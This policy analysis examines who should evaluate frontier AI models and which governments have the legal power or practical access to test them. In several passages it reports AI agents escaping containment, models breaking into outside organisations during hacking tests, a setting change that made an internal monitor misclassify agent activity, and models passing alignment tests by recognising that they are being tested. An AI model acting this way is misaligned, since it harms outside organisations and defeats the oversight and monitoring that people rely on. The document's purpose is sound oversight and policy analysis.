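Developers worry that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only people who follow the rules, so it gives a criminal no defence. This argument works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account bans, because a company that waits to find out why someone is asking about nerve agents may already have helped them. For the most dangerous subjects, vetting researchers first makes more sense, even though it excludes some good ones.

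More testers could also cause more accidents. AISI's agents attacked outsiders during a badly contained test, and a small university laboratory might have nobody monitoring its network. A safe harbour for experiments with hacking agents should therefore require researchers to contain the agents as well as act in good faith.

Copying is harder to police. A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, and to the developer this may look much like a large evaluation, since both involve sending thousands of prompts and saving every reply. HackerOne's statement excludes research that duplicates a system to create a competing product, but a developer can't see a user's purpose in the traffic. Trusted universities could vouch for their own researchers, which would damage science less than secretly giving suspicious users worse answers.

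Privacy is rarely a reason to refuse ordinary testing, because researchers write their own prompts. It is a serious concern when they want to study real conversations, for example to learn whether people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Researchers could analyse these records on the developer's premises with the names removed, but people reveal so much about themselves to chatbots that they may still be identifiable.

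### Which risks this route can cover

Outside researchers are well placed to study failures that appear in ordinary use of a released product, such as bias, false information, leaks of personal data, weak safeguards in less common languages and hidden text that hijacks an agent. These problems vary with the user and the setting, so a large, diverse group of testers has an advantage over a small expert team. Outside researchers can also discover that a problem affects several companies.

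Outside researchers are much less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because most of them see it only after release. They could not have tested GPT-6.1 Astra or the OpenAI agent that escaped during training. They also cannot tell from a public product whether a company protects its model weights or follows its own policies, and the product's safeguards may hide what the model can do.

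Downloadable models are a partial exception, since researchers can remove the safeguards themselves and study the internals. But this research too usually begins after release, when the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

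## The case for dividing the work by type of risk

Developers, governments, auditors and outside researchers can each find problems that the others would miss, so some researchers conclude that each test should go to whoever is best placed to run it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) contains an early version of this argument. It gives developers the main responsibility for testing their own systems but describes governments, civic groups and other outsiders as often better placed to study the effects on society.

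### Lessons from nine other industries

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine existing audit systems, which cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. Stein and colleagues first published the paper as *Public vs Private Bodies* and revised it in August 2025.

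Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where a few companies dominated the market and where the industry scored high on "criticality". Criticality combines how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. In aviation, officials help develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors. There are too many devices for officials to examine each one, and a faulty one does relatively little harm.

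The paper turns this pattern into a procedure. A policymaker first asks whether a test is critical. If it is, a public body or an expert appointed by that body should run it. A company should choose its own auditor only when the risk is well understood and the test is standardised. For less critical tests, the policymaker asks who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently.

For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in testing for national security risks when the tests need sensitive information or grey-box or white-box access. They would leave most other audits to private firms under public supervision. They estimate that one threat might need up to a dozen auditors, and that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public staff. The division of work need not be permanent. In aviation and several of the other industries, officials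 learned from years of access, wrote clearer standards, and then let private auditors take over some of the work.

The paper describes what industries do but doesn't show whether it works. Its scoring also leaves open the most important question, which is where frontier AI falls on its scale from 1 to 3. Nuclear cybersecurity averages 2.66 and power-grid cybersecurity 1.86, while frontier AI gets a range from 1.7 to 2.86. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could accept the method and still conclude that private auditors should do nearly everything.

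### Who should design the tests

A government can run a test that somebody else designed. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers four ways to develop one. A government institute that designs a test alone can use classified information and stay independent of developers, but the work is expensive. Hiring contractors adds expertise but requires more coordination. Grants to third parties encourage experiments and replication but make quality harder to control. Developers have the expertise and can design tests cheaply, but they have a conflict of interest.

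The paper's abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing who designs a test, but the text lists only eight. Four depend on the risk: the expertise it requires, whether the information is classified, how urgent the test is, and whether the designer has good reason to want to prevent the harm. The other four depend on the method: access to the model, cost, technical skill, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works. A policymaker uses these criteria to rule out anyone who couldn't design the test, then chooses among the rest by speed and independence.

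A developer's conflict of interest is less worrying when a public body would notice a faulty test, so a developer can still be a suitable choice to run some experiments. Anyone with the right access can check whether a hacking challenge is solvable and whether a model solved it. An alignment test is much harder to verify, because a model may pass by recognising that it is being tested.

The two papers reach these assignments:

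| Test | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-box and white-box tests of national security risks | A public body or its appointed experts run and judge it (Stein and colleagues) | Severe, uncertain risks and sensitive information |
| Audits of governance and most audits of security | Private auditors under public oversight (Stein and colleagues) | Mature methods from other industries |
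| Standard black-box benchmarks | Private evaluators under public oversight (Stein and colleagues) | Little sensitive information, and competition may improve the tests |
| Detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, tested with deep access | A government institute designs it (Thurnherr and colleagues) | Possibly classified information, and government has the experts |
| Help with biological weapons from unclassified information, tested on human volunteers | Several publicly funded third parties design it, perhaps with developers as well (Thurnherr and colleagues) | Few experts, many possible routes to harm, no need for secrets |
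| Black-box tests of help with hacking | The same mixture (Thurnherr and colleagues) | Expertise exists inside and outside government |

Thurnherr and colleagues assign the two biology tests to different designers, so the choice of designer depends on secrecy and the method of testing as well as the type of risk. They assign none of their three examples to a government institute working with contractors, but AISI used that arrangement when it built its hardest simulated network with SpecterOps.

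Few laws divide the work this carefully. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal and policy provisions. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some count toward both figures because the document offers a choice.

### One claim under four arrangements

Suppose a developer claims that its model stays within its authorised scope when used internally. The claim matters because developers give their best models real work before anyone outside can use them. In early 2026 METR assessed internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make one very hard to stop.

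The claim doesn't fit neatly into either paper's categories. A model test can examine whether the model tends to exceed its instructions, and a security audit can examine whether the company's permissions would stop it. Whether anyone responds to an alert is a question of governance. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want evaluators inside the company to examine all three.

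Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents provides an example of why an outside model test isn't enough. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of that system and found that changing a single setting caused it to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, but Anthropic's own staff, who had that knowledge, hadn't found it.

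The table shows who would do each of the seven tasks. A bad result is *missed* if nobody finds it, *buried* if the public never learns of it, and *ignored* if nobody acts on it. In the government-run column, the institute is assumed to have no legal power over developers. The divided column builds on Charnock and colleagues' recommendations and adds a regulator that can overrule the developer.

| Task | Developer-run | Government-run | Auditor-run | Divided |
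|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question and threshold | Developer. *Missed* if it defines "scope" loosely | Institute. *Missed* if it considers only national security | Auditor, using a law or the developer's own policy. *Missed* if the standard is vague | Regulator sets the threshold; embedded evaluators add questions |
| Design the test | Developer. *Missed* if the designers share the monitoring team's blind spots | Institute. *Missed* if its simulation differs from real internal work | Auditor | Embedded evaluators, with secret scenarios from government |
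| Supply the model and computing power | Developer | Developer. *Missed* if the model has fewer tools or permissions than staff give it | Developer, on its premises. *Missed* if it leaves out a model | Developer, with a duty to match its own risk staff's access. *Missed* if it doesn't |
| Run the test | Developer | Institute | Auditor, on a sample. *Missed* outside the sample | Developer monitors all the time; evaluators attack the monitoring. *Missed* if each relies on the other |
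| Analyse the results | Developer. *Missed* if staff explain away awkward cases | Institute. *Missed* if it lacks the internal logs | Auditor | Embedded evaluators, with help from the developer's staff |
| Publish | Developer. *Buried* if it leaves the result out | Institute. *Buried* if the result is classified or politically awkward | Developer releases the auditor's report. *Buried* if it redacts too much | Embedded evaluators, with narrow redactions. *Buried* if the developer can end the agreement first |
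| Decide what follows | Developer. *Ignored* if a launch is at stake | Developer, on the institute's advice. *Ignored* if it disagrees | Developer. *Ignored* if the penalty is small | A named executive, then the board, then the regulator. *Ignored* if each waits for another |

The developer supplies the model in every column, so every arrangement needs either the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. Today's system is closest to the developer-run column, since frontier companies largely control the evaluation process, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). California requires developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the developers write these summaries themselves.

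Moving all the safety experiments to government would remove the commercial conflict but might add a political one. Stein and colleagues assume that public scrutiny keeps public bodies independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. Earlier in the year the center lost a new director after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic. A system in which auditors and developers also hold evidence would withstand political interference better than one that relied on this center alone.

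A bad result can also go unpublished when an auditor runs the experiment. METR let the four companies in its assessment withdraw silently before they approved any disclosure of confidential information, so a company that expected an embarrassing report could have left. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, with the developer allowed to remove only sensitive information. But they also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication, which would defeat much of the purpose of these requirements.

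### When each party relies on another

Although dividing the tasks makes it harder to bury a result, it also makes it more likely that one will be missed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are spread so widely that nobody has a complete view of the risks. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that people may shift the blame to others, to users or to the AI system.

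This happened in 2026 with Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking tests for developers. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models broke into real systems at three organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until late July, when OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. The earliest of the three cases dated from April. In August, a wider search found a fourth case, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

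Anthropic admitted that either company could have prevented the incidents by checking the internet connections beforehand or watching the tests live. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) calls responsibility diffuse when more than one party is responsible for the same outcome, as both companies were here. The result can be a "circle of blame".

Meta's response to a similar incident was closer to such a circle. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta attributed the problem to a misconfiguration by Irregular, and that Irregular replied that it was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed. Martin asked Irregular whether the problem had affected other clients, and the company declined to answer (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026).

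Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This would be a good rule for any system that divides the testing. Whoever starts a dangerous test should be fully responsible for containing it, even if another company built the environment and assured them it was offline. The rule would also apply to AISI, whose agents attacked outsiders the same summer.

Charnock and colleagues propose requiring a named senior employee to review the evaluators' findings and oversee the company's response. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to government. This would make a warning harder to ignore, but it wouldn't have helped with Irregular's tests, because nobody had a warning to pass on.

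To find that kind of mistake, someone has to check the points where one party's work meets another's. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a European body that would vet outside evaluators and audit tests run by developers, third parties and the EU's AI Office. *Regulating AI Agents* suggests pooling information in the AI Office or another central body. A central body that received reports from both Anthropic and Meta could have seen that they shared a supplier and warned the supplier's other customers. But everyone would then rely on that body too, so it would need to inspect some tests itself as well as collect reports.

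### Duplicated tests

Several parties may end up running the same experiment, which is often worthwhile, as OpenAI's and AISI's contrasting results for GPT-6 Astra showed. Duplication is wasteful when five governments run the same standard benchmark on the same model, or when each makes the developer negotiate a separate contract.

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators, already short of skilled people, may have to take staff off tests of unreleased models to work inside companies. They recommend contract templates and shared methods, which would reduce paperwork but wouldn't create more experts. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that countries specialise, with institutes near the frontier companies designing the tests that need deep access and perhaps running some of them for other countries. That would save more work than templates and shared methods, but any mistake in a test would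 affect every country that relied on the result.

### Leaked questions

A test loses much of its value if its questions end up in a model's training data, and each additional party involved could leak them. Developers also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly. It explores using cryptography and specialised hardware to run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US center began working on confidential evaluation with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026.

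These methods suit an automated set of questions better than an investigation of internal use. Embedded evaluators have to ask staff for records and work on the company's systems. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers supervise evaluators, log their activity and screen what they take away. But the developer would also see which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for, and could fix only those. Unannounced tests would help only if the supervisors didn't warn the people being examined.

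### Delay

Handing work from one organisation to another takes time. After the Irregular incidents, Anthropic had to agree terms with METR before METR could begin an independent investigation, which Anthropic says will initially run for eight weeks. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, arguing that evaluators already working inside a company could start sooner because they would have contracts and access in place and would know the systems. For urgent new risks, Thurnherr and colleagues would give more weight to speed when choosing who designs the test, even if that meant somewhat less independence.

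Continuous assessment suits internal use, where the risk begins before release and continues afterwards. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than a single assessment when a model goes on sale. But periodic assessments don't remove the delay from testing whether a new model can help with biological weapons. Those tests can't start until the model is nearly finished, and the developer has to hold back the release while several parties complete their work.

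## Do governments with legal powers have access to the models?

A regulator that can overrule a developer is of little use if it can't see the evidence. Critics of the present arrangement say that the public bodies with legal authority usually aren't the ones with access to the models. That was a fair description of Europe in the spring of 2026. The EU had an AI law and an office to enforce it, but The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that EU officials still depended on companies to volunteer access. AISI, which was not backed by such a law, was already testing Claude Mythos Preview.

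The position has since changed in the EU, and it has always varied between countries. A government may have a legal right to examine a model, a working copy of it, or enough skilled staff to learn something from it, but having one doesn't guarantee the others.

### What the EU may demand

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm such as a chemical attack or a loss of control over AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* set out the Commission's three main powers.

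Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may demand the documents the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. It can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office must first consult a board of the member states. It can act only if the information it got under Article 91 wasn't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The developer must then provide access through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this right of access as the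 most significant part of Article 92.

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

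Article 92 doesn't specify how deep the access must be. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can set a minimum speed and capacity, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for a proper test.

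The Commission can require a developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer can't see which weaknesses they are looking for. In principle, the EU can therefore demand the employee-level access that METR has to request, with more privacy for its evaluators.

Finding independent experts may be harder. Before it appoints one, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Most people with experience evaluating frontier models have such contracts, because they gained their experience through that work. The regulation doesn't bar these evaluators from being appointed, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for expertise. It can avoid an open call for candidates by appointing members of the scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to the European Commission's *Commission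 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The regulation also gives the Commission an emergency power to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can use this power if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the US Senate contains no power this strong. But the EU does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. And if a model proved dangerous even though its developer had followed the rules, the developer could argue that there was no violation to act on.

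### Who has to use outside testers in the EU

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November that the EU's AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act itself requires developers to evaluate these models, but the requirement to use outsiders comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act.

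Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks. The two main exceptions are when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, another model already shown to be acceptable, and when the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception could be important because evaluators are in short supply.

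Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Tech Policy Press. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that a company may comply in some other way. Meta could therefore argue that good internal testing is enough, and the AI Office would have to convince Meta or a court that it is not.

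Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, raises a problem that access alone would not solve. Developers still decide much of what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. An official with complete access to a model could still be measuring it against a threshold that the developer picked. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these decisions, which would show each developer's choices without dictating them.

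### What the EU has asked so far

The AI Office used Article 91 within a month of gaining the power. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

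The Commission first used its new authority to ask some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. It did not name the companies, and it left out some it had already been in close contact with. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

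These letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies have a legal duty to answer, but Euractiv explains that if one doesn't, the Commission has to send a further request before it can fine the company for not replying. In August every company answered, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* (2026), and the AI Office was still studying the answers in November.

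On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the escaped agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, which affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen said the reports did not give her a complete picture and that she had learned of some cases from the press. She suspected that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

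A legal power to demand information can't produce information that the company doesn't have. Anthropic did not notice until late July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, in one case as far back as April. If an official had asked the company in June for a list of such incidents, it could have given an honest but incomplete answer. Someone would have had to search the logs or test the containment directly to discover the break-ins.

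### Whether the EU has tested a frontier model

An EU body is testing a frontier model, but the AI Office doesn't seem to have used Article 92 to get access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic proposed access in late May, and the two sides spent months negotiating its type and scope. ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

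According to The Decoder, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May on its own initiative, when the Commission had already held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting any access. Such differences can be expected in a voluntary system, where each company decides how much to cooperate.

The EU could only negotiate for most of that summer, because its powers did not apply until 2 August. But its talks with Anthropic went on for more than a month after that date, and when they succeeded the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement". The Commission may have had good reasons not to issue a formal demand. It would have had to consult the member states first, and it could have ended up in court. It also needed somewhere secure to keep a model that is unusually good at hacking, and it was still building its own secure test environments in September,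 according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The US government also made access harder. Bloomberg reports that the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, during the negotiations. Foreign institutions' access to Mythos stayed uncertain even after the White House eased the rules, according to the same report. If the Commission had demanded Mythos while the restrictions were in force, Anthropic might have had to choose between an EU fine and breaking US law. Any power over a company based in another country has this weakness, including the EU's power over the leading American developers.

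Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from late November, signed by three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They urged the leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding parts of the Act depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

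### Staff and willingness

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission announced 38 more staff as enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on testing.

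Forty people would make a respectable testing team, but that is a small staff for a regulator. Stein and colleagues estimated that a single threat might need up to a dozen auditors. At that rate the whole unit could study three threats at once, but it also has to read documents and incident reports from many companies.

The European Commission may interview company staff during an investigation, and it has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier companies. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". The workshop's questions include how long evaluators should stay, who should decide whether they are qualified, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact what they publish. The EU has the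 legal right to this kind of access but has not yet settled how anyone would use it.

Using the powers could also cause political conflict with the United States. The Trump administration has criticised the EU's digital rules, and the dispute grew after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law. If the Commission wants to avoid another confrontation, it has a reason not to use the powers while companies are still answering its questions.

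### Models that are still in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied to the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some experts therefore think the Act did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* (2026).

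A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (2026) took a wider view, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but considers them applicable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico expects this reading to lead to the first legal battles over the Act.

The wide view is reasonable, because a company should not be able to call an attack on a real business a test. But even if the courts accept it, the Act would apply only after a model had escaped containment. The official's statement leaves little room to inspect a well-contained model that is behaving badly in training. Stan says the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the wording of Article 92 does not obviously forbid this, so a developer and the Commission could easily disagree about when the power begins.

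The timing of access matters more than most disputes about scope, because a regulator that has to wait for a release would never see a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved.

### Britain has access without a statute

The UK has no frontier AI law. AISI is part of a government department, and nothing obliges a developer to give it a model, answer its questions or act on its findings. The government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are unenforceable statements of intent. Other British regulators can demand information from AI companies about matters such as personal data and online safety, but none has a general power to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

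In practice, AISI has had some of the best access of any public body, including to unreleased models and models without their usual filters. It began with £100 million of public money in 2023 and built a technical staff faster than most governments have. Its skill gives developers a reason to cooperate, because they learn about their own models from its tests.

But developers can stop cooperating, or another government can interfere. According to a single unnamed source in Bloomberg's report, AISI was not given Mythos 5.1 either. Bloomberg does not explain why. AISI had tested the first Mythos model before almost anyone else outside the United States, but if the report is right, it had no way to insist on testing the latest one. The UK would then have lacked access just as the EU did, even though the EU has the legal power to insist on it.

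### The United States has both, in separate places

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also relies on agreements with developers for access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. The centre can't stop a release or demand a model from a company that hasn't agreed. Its budget has been small by industry standards. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

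For a time the federal government had more authority. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national emergencies, to require developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. This gave officials a right to the results but not access to the models. Because the requirement rested on an executive order, President Trump was able to revoke it when he took office in January 2025, little more than a year later.

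The Commerce Department has since shown that it can cut off access to a model without an AI law. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and it needed neither the company's agreement nor a test result from CAISI. But export controls only let officials block a transfer, not examine the model or require the developer to explain how it behaves.

CAISI belongs to the same department. A developer is therefore negotiating its voluntary agreement with officials whose colleagues can take its product off the market, and it might hesitate to refuse them. This probably makes CAISI's access more secure than its legal position alone would. It also makes the access depend on the company's relations with the administration, which can worsen for reasons unrelated to safety.

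In May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering federal review of models before release. The White House Accord of 29 September, in which six companies made voluntary promises to work with outside auditors or evaluators, did not establish such a review. It gives CAISI no right to access a model, and it doesn't make release depend on an auditor's findings. Congress would have to pass something like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill or the FRONTIER Act to back the government's testers with legal powers.

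### What California and New York learn

Two states have gone further than the federal government in requiring developers to report to them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

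The Hugging Face break-in was the most serious AI incident of the year, and it reportedly did not trigger this duty. The definition explains why. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
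- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour doesn't count.

The legislature wrote the law for disasters, and this incident was the kind of warning that might precede one. Nobody died or suffered physical injury at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category is the closest fit, since the agents got out of an environment meant to contain them. But OpenAI could argue that the agents exploited a technical flaw and did not deceive the company, or that the incident did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

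The EU's rules worked better in this case, at least to the extent that OpenAI and Anthropic filed reports. Under a broader definition, officials may receive many reports of minor failures, but this seems manageable with only a few frontier developers. An office that hears only about deaths and billion-dollar losses will learn very little in most years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither state's law lets officials test a model or demand a copy of one. New York and California come closest to the critics' description, since they have authority over developers but no access to the models. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would give an outsider a better view of a company,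 but the state would still receive only a redacted report.

### China tests before release, mostly for content

China is the clearest exception to the critics' claim. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the process with its local branches. Officials can inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help.

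Companies do much of the testing themselves, following an official standard. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions about forbidden content, and a model passes if at least 90% of a sample of its answers are acceptable. Companies use another set of questions to check whether the model refuses what it should. Officials have also reportedly asked models their own questions before approving them.

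Here one authority can demand a test, take part in it and refuse permission to launch. But the tests mainly cover political content, along with discrimination, privacy and similar harms. A model could pass them all and still be good at designing a biological weapon, as long as its answers to the regulator's questions did not reveal that ability. The system shows that a government can test many models before release if it decides to. It provides much less evidence about whether officials could judge if an agent will escape its developer's control, which is harder.

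The rules are also limited to services for the public in China, so a model that a company uses only internally can fall outside them. The EU's law has the same gap.

### Evidence through courts and inquiries

Officials who can't test a model may still be able to find out what happened after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI developers, and an Australian parliamentary inquiry is taking evidence. Virkkunen pointed out that several US states had opened investigations.

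In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath, and a judge can penalise a company that hides evidence. The FTC can compel documents and testimony before it sues. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California could obtain relevant internal messages and logs that SB 53 does not require the company to hand over. Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to see internal messages about safety only at their third level of assurance.

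A parliamentary inquiry has less power but usually works in public. Australians have a direct interest because escaped agents attacked Australian websites as well as American and European ones, according to Punto Informatico. A committee can summon witnesses and publish their testimony. But it would struggle to compel an American company's engineers to attend from abroad, and it can only make recommendations to the government.

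These routes share some weaknesses. They begin after an incident or a suspected offence, and they can take years, by which time the company will have replaced the model several times. A lawsuit is about whether someone broke a particular law, so the most important safety question may never come up. The court may keep technical evidence confidential, or the company may settle before anybody presents it. Investigators also need the company to have kept its logs. LaRoche has pointed out that state reporting laws don't specify what evidence a developer must keep after an incident. A company does have to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit.

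Courts are therefore poor at preventing a dangerous release, but they can make developers more careful about what they claim, because a company that exaggerates its safety tests risks having its staff's messages read out in court.

### Power, access and capacity

| Place | What officials may demand | May they test a model without the developer's agreement? | Access in practice | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
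| European Union | Documents, answers, incident reports and, for an evaluation, the model itself | Yes, on either of two legal grounds; disputed for models not yet on the market | ENISA has Mythos 5 by agreement, after months of talks | Over 140 staff in the AI Office, over 40 of them in AI safety |
| United Kingdom | Nothing under a frontier AI law | No, except for models anyone can download | Early access to many models, by agreement | £100 million at the start in 2023; an experienced technical staff |
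| United States (federal) | No general right to test results; export controls can block access to a model | No, except for models anyone can download | Tests before release, by agreement with five developers | Up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024 |
| California and New York | Safety frameworks and incident reports | No | Reports only | Receive and review reports; no testing institute |
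| China | Security assessments, registration and explanations of data and algorithms | Yes, for public services | Tests before launch, mainly for forbidden content | A national regulator with local branches |

Legal authority and access to the models are separate in California and New York, which receive reports about models they can't examine. They are also separate in Britain, where AISI can examine models but can't require developers to allow it. In the US government, a single department has both, but no law connects them.

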